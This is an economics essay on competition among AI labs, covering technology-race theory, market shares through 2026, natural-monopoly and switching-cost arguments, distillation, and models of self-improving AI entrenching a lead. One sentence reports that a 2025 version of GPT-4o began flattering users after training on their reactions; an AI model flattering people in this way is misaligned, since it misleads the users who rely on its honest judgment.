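A firm can also hurry by adopting a technology before it is ready or cheap enough. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this in 1985 by studying two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time.

Suppose a machine costs 100 today and gets cheaper every year. The first firm to buy one earns an extra 15 a year until its rival buys one in year 4. The table compares buying first at each possible date with waiting until year 4.

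| First firm buys in | Price of the machine | Extra profit before year 4 | Extra cost compared with year 4 | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Year 1 | 70 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 38 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Year 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that knew it would be first could wait until year 2 and gain 10. But its rival also wants that 10 and can get most of it by buying slightly earlier. The first firm expects this, so it has to buy even earlier. The date moves earlier until buying first is no better than buying second, which in this example is a little before year 1. The fear of coming second makes the firm buy more than a year too early and eliminates the whole gain. If owning the only machine were worth 20 a year instead of 15, even buying in year 0 would gain 10, so the firms wouldn't wait at all.

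### Do real firms race?

The disk drive industry was a good one for testing these theories. A drive that stored more data in the same space sold at a much higher markup, and patents played little part, so a firm had to keep improving to stay ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied manufacturers from 1971 to 1988 and measured each firm's position in the race by the storage density of its best drive. Lerner then recorded whether each firm brought out a denser drive, how large the improvement was and how long it took.

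By all three measures, the firms that innovated most were those in the middle, whose best drives had between 25% and 74% of the leader's density. The leader was less likely than these firms to bring out a better drive, made smaller improvements when it did, and took longer. Lerner saw this as support for Reinganum's argument that challengers try harder. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and where there were many new competitors. Strategy should matter less in both cases, so the weaker pattern also fits a race.

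Gilbert's simpler explanation is that improving a mediocre drive is easier than improving the best one in the world. A leader that is far enough ahead can also slow down for a while without losing its lead. The average firm faced about 25 competitors, so each had only about a 4% chance of leading next if all were equally good. Leaders could therefore lose their positions often even if they invested much more than any single rival. Lerner's results show that followers catch up quickly, but not how much of the followers' effort came from fear of other firms.

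Drug companies provide a more direct test of whether firms respond to each other. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, obtained internal records of what ten large companies spent on individual research programmes over more than 17 years. If the companies were racing, then when one spent more on, say, blood pressure drugs, its competitors should have changed their own spending on them.

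They found almost no sign of this. Companies' spending levels were only weakly related, and the relationship disappeared after accounting for scientific opportunities that affected all the companies. Changes in one company's spending had no detectable connection with changes in another's. When competitors made discoveries, a company's research tended to become more productive, which suggests that it learned from them.

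The history of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, shows how this could happen. Squibb patented the first one in 1977, and Gilbert reports that nine companies patented others over the next eight years. Squibb and Merck, the first two companies, still had 90% of American sales in 1990. The contest formula would predict heavy spending when the gap between early and late companies is that large. The companies may all have expected rivals and spent heavily from the start, in which case they wouldn't have needed to adjust their budgets in response to each other. Cockburn and Henderson accept that strategic rivalry could still be at work, but they doubt that the companies wasted most of the prize on racing each other. Their study covers only the discovery of promising drugs, before clinical trials, so the companies might have raced during the trials.

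A third line of research compares whole industries. In 2005, Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and three co-authors published a study of British listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose as competition increased from a low level, then fell when competition became very strong, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

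Their explanation again depends on how close the firms are in technology. When competition is fierce, firms that are level make little profit, so they gain a lot by getting ahead. More competition therefore makes them innovate more. A firm far behind can only hope to draw level, and more competition discourages it by reducing the profit from doing so. Where competition is mild, firms tend to be level, so more competition increases innovation overall. Where competition is already fierce, more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition reduces innovation overall.

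Other evidence for an upside-down U is mixed. Wendy Carlin, Mark Schaffer and Paul Seabright studied companies in 24 formerly communist countries and found that having a few rivals went with more innovation than having none or many. But the study relied on the companies' own reports of how much competition they faced and how well they did. Richard Levin and colleagues found a similar curve in American data in 1985. Innovation was highest where the four largest firms had 50 to 60% of the market. The curve became much weaker when they took account of scientific opportunities and how well firms could profit from their own inventions. Industries with rich opportunities may attract both research and a particular number of firms.

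A sudden change in competition gives a better test, because opportunities don't usually change at the same time. Aghion and other co-authors studied foreign companies' entry into British industries between 1987 and 1993, when privatisation, new merger rules and the European single market opened up many of them. Local firms tended to innovate more after foreigners arrived if their industry's productivity growth kept pace with that of the same industry in the United States. In industries that lagged, local firms didn't innovate more, and sometimes they innovated less. By the same logic, a strong new competitor should speed up a lab weeks behind the AI frontier more than one years behind.

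## Does a technical lead turn into market dominance?

The reward for winning a race depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose having the best model earns a lab an extra $1.4 billion a quarter, the rough estimate for Anthropic over the summer. If rivals catch up after six months, the lead brings in $2.8 billion. If customers stay for ten years, it brings in $56 billion, which makes the gap between winner and loser twenty times as large.

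Leads in AI have been short so far. The company that earns the most has changed, although a few companies still earn most of the money. The best reason to expect longer leads is that AI could speed up AI research.

### How market shares have changed since 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market, according to Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*. By November 2024 several rivals had nearly caught up. OpenAI's share of sales fell more slowly than its technical lead. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) how businesses divided their spending on language models:

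| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

OpenAI lost almost half its market share in two years and is no longer the leader. But the combined share of the three companies rose from 69% to 88%, and the market became harder for small developers.

Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in total revenue too. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August, below the $65 billion Anthropic had reached in July. OpenAI's revenue had risen 35% in less than two months after it released GPT-5.6, so a company that has fallen behind can also recover quickly by releasing a good model.

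Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to businesses, measures the share of its American customers that pay each AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the Musk company that sells the Grok models. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts any payment during the month. A firm that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $20 million, so the percentages don't show each AI company's share of spending.

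OpenAI still leads among consumers, but its lead has shrunk. ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from more than half at the start of 2026 to 46.4% on 31 May, according to the research firm Sensor Tower (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). Google's Gemini gained users over the same period, though ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

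In June 2026 the US government in effect banned Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Caffier 2026, *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted*). Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so either few customers left when the lab lost its best product or new ones more than replaced them. Most customers may not have needed the banned models. In July, businesses spent 3.5 times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to figures from Ramp that Willison also reproduces.

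### Are AI models a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns costs as much as the first but carries only part of the traffic. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the same economics, since training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap.

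Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year. The table shows each company's yearly cost per customer if it trains one model a year.

| Customers in the market | One company | Two equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $20 | $30 |
| 1 billion | $11 | $12 |

In the small market, a company with all the customers could charge $25 and make a profit, while two companies sharing them would lose money at that price. In the large market, having all the customers gives a company an advantage of only a dollar, which a rival could overcome by offering a slightly better model.

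Goldstein and Salib's essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) argues that AI resembles the large market. It cites estimates that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion, compared with roughly $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. This comparison is too favourable to the essay's argument because it leaves out researchers' salaries, experiments and failed training runs. A frontier lab also has to pay for a new model every few months. Still, revenue has grown severalfold since 2025, and several companies now earn enough to pay for their own frontier models.

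Goldstein and Salib also point out that catching up keeps getting cheaper. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a better model from late 2024, cost just over $5 million. That figure doesn't include the research that made the run so cheap.

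A lab with much less computing power than the leader can also train a model that predicts only slightly worse. Early research at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to its training compute raised to the power 0.05, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error about 12% higher. However, a small difference in prediction error can determine whether a model finishes a long programming job, and customers pay a lot for models that do.

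These arguments are strongest against a monopoly on abilities that are a year old. They do not rule out one company staying three months ahead indefinitely and charging extra for the newest abilities.

Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that economies of scale could concentrate the market over time. They particularly worried that it might "tip", with a small lead attracting so many customers that rivals could no longer keep up. Goldstein and Salib reply that such analyses predate reasoning models, which learn to work through problems in many steps, and predate DeepSeek's demonstration of how cheaply a follower could catch up. The objection about DeepSeek is fair, since Korinek and Vipra finished their paper two months before DeepSeek released its R1 model. But they had already described fierce competition, including xAI's rise to third place within 17 months of its founding, so the two sides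 disagree mainly about the future. Reasoning models weaken the part of the monopoly argument that concerns data, but they also need a great deal of computing to train.

### Do more users make a better model?

Every new member of a social network makes it more useful to the others. AI could have a similar feedback loop, in which the developer of a popular model collects more conversations and trains on them, the model improves, and more people use it.

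Goldstein and Salib think this loop has become weak. Reasoning models improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and the developer strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. If a model attempts a hard equation 1,000 times and gets it right five times, training makes the reasoning in those five attempts more likely. A lab needs good problems and automatic ways to check the answers, and it can make both without customers. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began flattering people.

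OpenAI's history is better evidence about whether user data keeps a company ahead. ChatGPT has had more users than any other assistant since 2022, so OpenAI's models should have stayed ahead if user data gave a large advantage. But Anthropic matched OpenAI in October 2026 and took the record in November. User data could matter more for practical jobs that are hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do.

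### Do customers stay with one company?

If switching suppliers is difficult or expensive, a lab can keep its customers after it loses its technical lead. AI companies regularly retire old models, which forces software developers to choose a replacement and tests whether they stay with the same company. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the public code site GitHub for changes developers made after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced it would retire a model.

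Of the 2,236 code changes that named the new model, only 8% switched to another company's model. Another 16% added a second company's model alongside the first, and roughly 70% stayed with the same supplier. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely than others to switch suppliers. Yet switching took little work. The typical change added 14 lines of code, and only applications built on a customised model needed hundreds.

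Model lifetimes are now about 6 to 12 months, so if 8% of applications leave at each retirement, a developer would lose 8 to 15% of them a year. That is slow enough to protect a leader for a while. But Kim's sample consists of public projects, many of them small, and a customer with a large AI bill has more reason to compare providers. Data on retirements also don't show what customers do when a rival releases a much better model.

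People often use several models at once. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a small 2026 survey, found that 170 active users had an average of 2.83 AI services and that only 17.6% used one. Ramp's figures suggest businesses do the same. In October, 56.8% of its customers paid for some AI product. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both, or about half of those buying AI. A firm that already has accounts with two labs can give its next project to whichever is better without moving any old software. In a market growing this fast, these new projects are enough to change the leader within a year or two, even if few customers cancel.

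### Chips, money and staff

A lab can't train or sell a frontier model without an enormous number of chips. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) argues that large technology companies can use their control of computing, data, models and sales channels to determine which competitors succeed. For example, a cloud company could give its own lab priority access to scarce chips, or put its own assistant on every phone it sells. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that market concentration could increase further as suppliers buy stakes in the labs they supply.

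This kind of power protects the companies that own the chips and the sales channels, which may not be the ones with the best model. In 2017 Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, with help from Google's competitors. Microsoft alone had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. As long as Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to supply labs, a lab that one of them refuses can go to another. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument and accept that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models.

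Success also makes it cheaper to raise money. In February 2026 Anthropic sold $30 billion of new shares at a valuation of $380 billion, so the buyers got about 8% of the company. A lab worth $100 billion after raising the same amount would have given up 30%. But investors also fund challengers. Anthropic was earning less than OpenAI when it raised that money. SpaceXAI, which Kharazian credits with an "immense compute advantage", increased its share of Ramp's customers by half in October.

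The leader attracts skilled researchers, who like to work where the best models and the most chips are. But they can also leave and take what they know, as Anthropic's founders did. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs can save the new employer months by telling it which approaches failed, without taking any code. The American chip industry grew in a similar way. AT&T's laboratories invented the transistor, and Corrigan describes how former employees such as William Shockley started semiconductor companies after a 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license its patents.

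### Learning from the leader's answers

A follower can also learn from a leading model through distillation, in which it sends that model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would cost $50,000, while the leader may have spent billions developing the model that produced them.

Distillation works best for abilities that show up clearly in the answers, and the copy is usually somewhat worse than the original. Labs can protect their lead by banning accounts that send suspiciously many questions or by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. They can also keep their best model private, but then it earns nothing from outside customers.

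Open-weight models spread the gains further, because once one follower catches up and publishes its parameters, every other company can start from there instead of repeating the work. The best open-weight models are only three or four months behind, so a leader has roughly that long to charge a high price for a new ability before customers have a free substitute. The substitute doesn't have to be equally good at everything, but Gertz and Kilcrease consider it very uncertain how much of the market will settle for models that are good enough.

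Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which this erosion continues. The world economy reaches $672 trillion by 2045, and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition leaves them a profit margin of 1%, about that of an American grocery chain. Each company therefore makes $100 billion a year in profit, about as much as the most profitable technology companies make today. The gap between the first company and the fourth would be fairly small.

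### What happened to earlier pioneers

Business writers used to assume that the first company in a market had a lasting advantage, but the surveys that seemed to confirm this were flawed. Pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average in these surveys, which covered only existing businesses and so missed pioneers that had gone bankrupt. The surveys also relied on companies to say whether they had been first, and a successful company can easily come to believe wrongly that it was.

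Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) avoided both problems by using newspaper and trade magazine reports from when each product was new. It traced about 500 brands in 50 kinds of product. Almost half of the pioneers (47%) had failed, and the average pioneer had only 10% of its market. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies decades before Pampers, which many people think was the first brand. The companies that became early leaders did much better than the pioneers, and they entered the market an average of 13 years later.

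Being first to sell a product differs from having the best technology, so these results only partly apply to the AI race. They fit the history of Google, which invented the transformer before other companies built the first popular products with it. ChatGPT created the mass market for AI assistants and still leads it after four years, but most of the pioneers Golder and Tellis studied had far longer to lose their positions. AI also differs from the products they studied, such as nappies, because it could help design its next version.

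### Could self-improving AI make a lead permanent?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors. A leader with better models could then do research faster than its rivals, so a small lead might grow.

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. A lab's research becomes three times as fast as today when its models reach a certain level of ability, and nine times as fast when they reach a second, higher level. The table measures ability in months of progress at today's speed, with the first level at 0 and the second at 9.

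| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 9 | 27 |

The gap in ability becomes nine times as large, but the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't stop the follower from reaching the leader's earlier level. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use its temporary advantage to hold the follower back. It could win most of the customers and buy the chips the follower needs, or keep its new models private so the follower can't copy them.

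Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when an advantage of this kind lasts. The model follows two competing economies, not two companies. Its simplest version tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (Q) and in how widely it uses AI (D):

change in Q per year = −a·Q + b·D

change in D per year = r·Q − c·D

Here a and c measure how quickly the follower closes each gap by copying and catching up, b measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and r measures how strongly better technology increases use. If a and c are both positive, the lead shrinks when a × c is larger than b × r and grows when it is smaller.

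Suppose the leader is 10% ahead in both, and each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If b and r are both 0.1, feedback offsets only part of that loss, and the lead falls to about 5% after seven years. If they are both 0.3, feedback is stronger than catching up, and the lead grows to about 20% over the same period. A temporary advantage can therefore become lasting without any self-improvement.

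During a chip shortage, the leader can't use its AI more widely until it gets more hardware, which gives the follower time to catch up. But the leader is also richer, and if it spends enough of its extra income on chips, the shortage protects the leader instead. Self-improvement makes a gap in technology widen by itself.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for these and other quantities. In about a fifth of them, the two economies moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Self-improvement was present in 96% of these extreme cases.

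Sytsma chose ranges of values that put self-improvement in about five-eighths of all the simulations, so these figures are not real-world probabilities. Comparing the simulations with and without self-improvement is more informative. Roughly 78% of those with it ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. When the follower responded to a fivefold income gap with the toughest restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, it avoided the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement but only 12% of those with it.

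The result depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress reaches its rivals. In the case with the strongest self-improvement, Sytsma assumed that AI would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would stay out of its rival's reach. The technology gap would then double about every 17 months. If the rival got all of the speed-up, the gap would not grow. Nobody has measured the share that stays out of reach. It is probably lower between two labs in San Francisco that hire each other's staff than between two hostile countries, and it could rise if labs kept their best models for their own research.

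Market shares since 2023 don't suggest that any lab has begun to gain a permanent advantage, since the leader has changed repeatedly. But even a small chance of such an advantage could matter more to a lab than ordinary sales. If its managers saw a 5% chance that being first would bring a permanent advantage worth $1 trillion, that chance would be worth $50 billion to them, about 18 times the $2.8 billion from a six-month lead.

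## Is competition what makes AI companies move so fast?

Rivalry has clearly changed when AI companies release products and what they tell their staff to work on. It is harder to show that it has made the technology itself advance faster, because the computing power behind the best models was growing just as quickly before ChatGPT created a mass market.

### Decisions that followed a rival's move

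Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before ChatGPT and kept them from the general public. Google had demonstrated one called LaMDA in 2021, and Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that it did so partly because some of its executives feared another company would release a chatbot first. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, a week after Anthropic released Claude.

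In December 2022 Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. That was still true the following March, but by then a competitor's chatbot, ChatGPT, was hugely popular. Its popularity increased the danger of losing to a rival, and it also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which raised the income Google could expect from one.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 better separates the effect of competition from that of expected profits. Investors took it as a sign that AI might be less profitable than they had hoped, and Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day. If expected profits alone set the pace, the labs should have slowed down. Instead, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Eight days after the crash, Alphabet announced $75 billion of capital spending for the year, up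 from about $52 billion. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's safety mission, notes that the investment firm Lightspeed sent the company the first $1 billion of a new investment on the day of the crash. Managers may not have lowered their own profit expectations, though. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that people would use more AI if it became cheaper.

OpenAI had its own "code red" on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. To keep up with Google, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising, which would have been a new source of income. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the model had been in development for months and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date. OpenAI also delayed advertising only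 briefly, announcing its first tests in mid-January.

Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI also began with fear of a rival. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. He estimated that Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal, and the company invested $1 billion the next month. The email became public as an exhibit in the US government's competition case against Google. The email is unusually good evidence because Scott wrote it privately and before the decision.

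Release dates are weaker evidence that competition makes labs move faster. Two of the three leading American labs made major announcements on the same day in March 2023, and again in February 2024, August 2025 and February 2026. If each lab made six such announcements a year on random working days, chance alone would produce about one coincidence in that time. Four looks like more than luck, but the count depends on which announcements qualify as major. A lab can also hold a finished model for a week to spoil a rival's launch without having developed it any faster.

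Companies respond to each other quickly when they bid for researchers. On the day OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind, Google's London lab, was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In 2025, after releasing a disappointing model, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, and Altman said it had offered some people signing bonuses of $100 million. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff that the company was revising its pay in response. This bidding raises costs and moves knowledge between labs, but it may not speed up the field as a whole, since each researcher hired this way leaves another lab.

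### Why executives fear spending too little

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

Part of this reasoning doesn't depend on rivals. Pichai pointed out that Google could use surplus data centres for its other businesses. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build $100 billion of data centres. If it builds them and demand for AI is weak, it can put half of them to other uses and wastes $50 billion. If it doesn't build them and demand is strong, its customers go to competitors and it loses $200 billion of profit. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of strong demand is above 20%. Without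 competitors, its customers would wait and building late would cost it only $60 billion, so building now would be worthwhile only if that chance were above about 45%. In this example, the company can have reason to invest even without rivals, but rivalry makes investing worthwhile at a much lower chance of strong demand.

Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that without enough computing power, it might not be able to train models as good as its rivals' (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents AI that helps build its successors as the core of the business plan and states that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to protect the model better against theft, and it tells investors that safety measures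 may slow it down relative to competitors (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)).

American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's list fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Its warning about competitors therefore doesn't prove that managers think about competitors every day, although the claim about self-improving AI goes well beyond routine caution.

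### Pressure from investors

A lab that can't pay for its computing from revenue has to convince investors that it is at or near the frontier. If a rival's better model lowers the lab's valuation, the lab has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and some investors may not invest at all. The lab must then either buy fewer chips, which weakens its next model, or release something impressive before it asks for money.

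In September 2026, OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)). The lower valuation hardly matters by itself, since raising $30 billion would mean selling about 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%. Losing $10 billion of funding matters more, because that would buy about 330,000 chips at $30,000 each. But AI-related shares were falling generally that autumn, so the shortfall doesn't show that investors were punishing OpenAI for its position in the race.

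Anthropic was under less immediate pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. But that would cover only about 15% of the roughly $900 billion it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from sales or new investors, and both could shrink if its models fell behind. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that labs going public must keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and must outpace competitors to earn back what the industry spends.

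The two companies also competed to go public first. OpenAI filed its papers one week after Anthropic, and Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) notes that investors have only so much money for such large offerings. Some analysts thought going first could be decisive because investors might not want both (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Investors would also judge the second company against the first one's valuation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

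OpenAI then gave up the chance to go public first. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing and said it was prioritizing safety (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)). Altman told Estrada that the company wouldn't rush (*OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026)). A company driven only by funding pressure would have found this hard. But judging by its later private fundraising, OpenAI may also have expected a poor price for its shares.

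Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote to make the company move faster. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). The law also requires the company to balance its investors' interests against the public's. Amodei said on the first day of trading that business pressure would not set the pace of development (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026)). But shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees, who receive part of their pay in shares.

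### Would a single company move as fast?

Companies might hurry even without competitors, and each possible reason predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | A lab changes its plans when a competitor gains on it, even if the market looks no more valuable |
| More compute gives better models | Compute grows at the same rate whether or not a close rival exists |
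| Cheap capital | Investment falls when interest rates rise |
| Scientific ambition or status | People build labs before there is a market, and publish what they find |
| Distrust of the leader | People start new labs to stop a particular company from leading, even with no plan for profit |

There is a strong case that even a monopolist would find bigger models worth building, because models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training before ChatGPT came out, took 67 times as many less than three years later, or growth of about 4.5-fold a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 in July 2025, growth was about 3.9-fold a year. The commercial race after ChatGPT therefore did not make the largest training runs grow faster.

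These figures have two weaknesses as a test. OpenAI was already competing with Google before 2022, so the earlier period doesn't show what a lone developer would do. It also takes far more money to quadruple a billion-dollar training run than a million-dollar one. Without a race, investors might have stopped paying for such growth, which would have slowed much more as a result.

AI could also speed up a lab that had no rivals, by contributing to its research. Amodei compares this speedup to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and says that Anthropic has chosen to drive at 90 (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). On this account, the technology sets the top speed and the company decides how fast to go, though even Anthropic's chosen speed is 50% faster than the old one.

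The behaviour of Microsoft and Amazon suggests that knowing how to build better models isn't a sufficient reason to race for the frontier. Both are rich and understand what compute can do, yet *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that their chief executives have publicly said they are content for others to lead. Each has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a stake in a rival narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose a company would earn 100 by winning and nothing by losing, a gap of 100. If it owns a quarter of the likely winner, it gets 25 even when it loses, and the gap shrinks to 75. Siegler adds that companies that aren't at the frontier can easily dismiss it, and that both companies still have teams trying to build leading models.

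Cheap capital explains less of the companies' speed. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023. Investment in many start-ups fell, but in 2023 Microsoft agreed to put a reported $10 billion more into OpenAI, and Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion. Low rates may have helped the labs get started, but they can't explain why investment in the labs grew after rates rose. Investors were unusually eager to fund AI in particular, mostly because of the technology's progress and expected profits.

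Scientific ambition is a good explanation for the early years. DeepMind's founders set up the lab in 2010 to "solve intelligence", when nobody was selling anything like ChatGPT, and for years DeepMind and Google published their most important methods. Companies later became less open. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Researchers who cared only about recognition would have published those details.

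Status is harder to test as a motive, since running a leading lab brings prestige whatever the founder's reasons. *Two Anthropics* reports that when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the top job or a merger of the two labs, and he declined both. The essay treats this as a sacrifice that showed he was serious about safety. But he already led his own lab, and OpenAI was in chaos that week, so he may not have thought he was giving up much.

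### Labs founded out of distrust

Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if someone was going to do it anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, with start-up-like pay for its staff if the project succeeded. Seven months later they announced OpenAI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that the thought of DeepMind winning caused him extreme stress.

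The founders soon came to distrust each other too. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that they had started the company to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled advanced AI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, but Sutskever objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could let Musk do the same.

These emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI over its change into a profit-making business. Fortune (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case after the jury found he had sued too late. Both sides chose emails that helped them, and in 2015 Altman was trying to win over Musk, a rich backer known to worry about Google. Money also mattered to at least one founder. In private notes from 2017, co-founder Greg Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the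 notes out of context. Still, the early bidding against DeepMind and the nonprofit structure both fit a group that cared who built the technology first, years before OpenAI had a product to sell.

Anthropic followed the same pattern. According to Contrary Research, its founders left OpenAI over safety and ethical concerns. They reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whatever they did, so careful developers had to be at the frontier to influence how others built it. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI as an alternative to it and to Google. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people, so a desire for quick profits is unlikely to explain its founding.

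If distrust alone drove the race, a lab should also stop racing when another lab it trusts takes the lead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with" and help a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AI more capable than people at most work. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue and on some tests, and OpenAI has kept competing. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic doesn't yet meet the charter's conditions. But the two labs' founders parted because they didn't trust each other, so a promise that depends on trust is unlikely to stop the race between them.

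### From fear of Google to commercial rivalry

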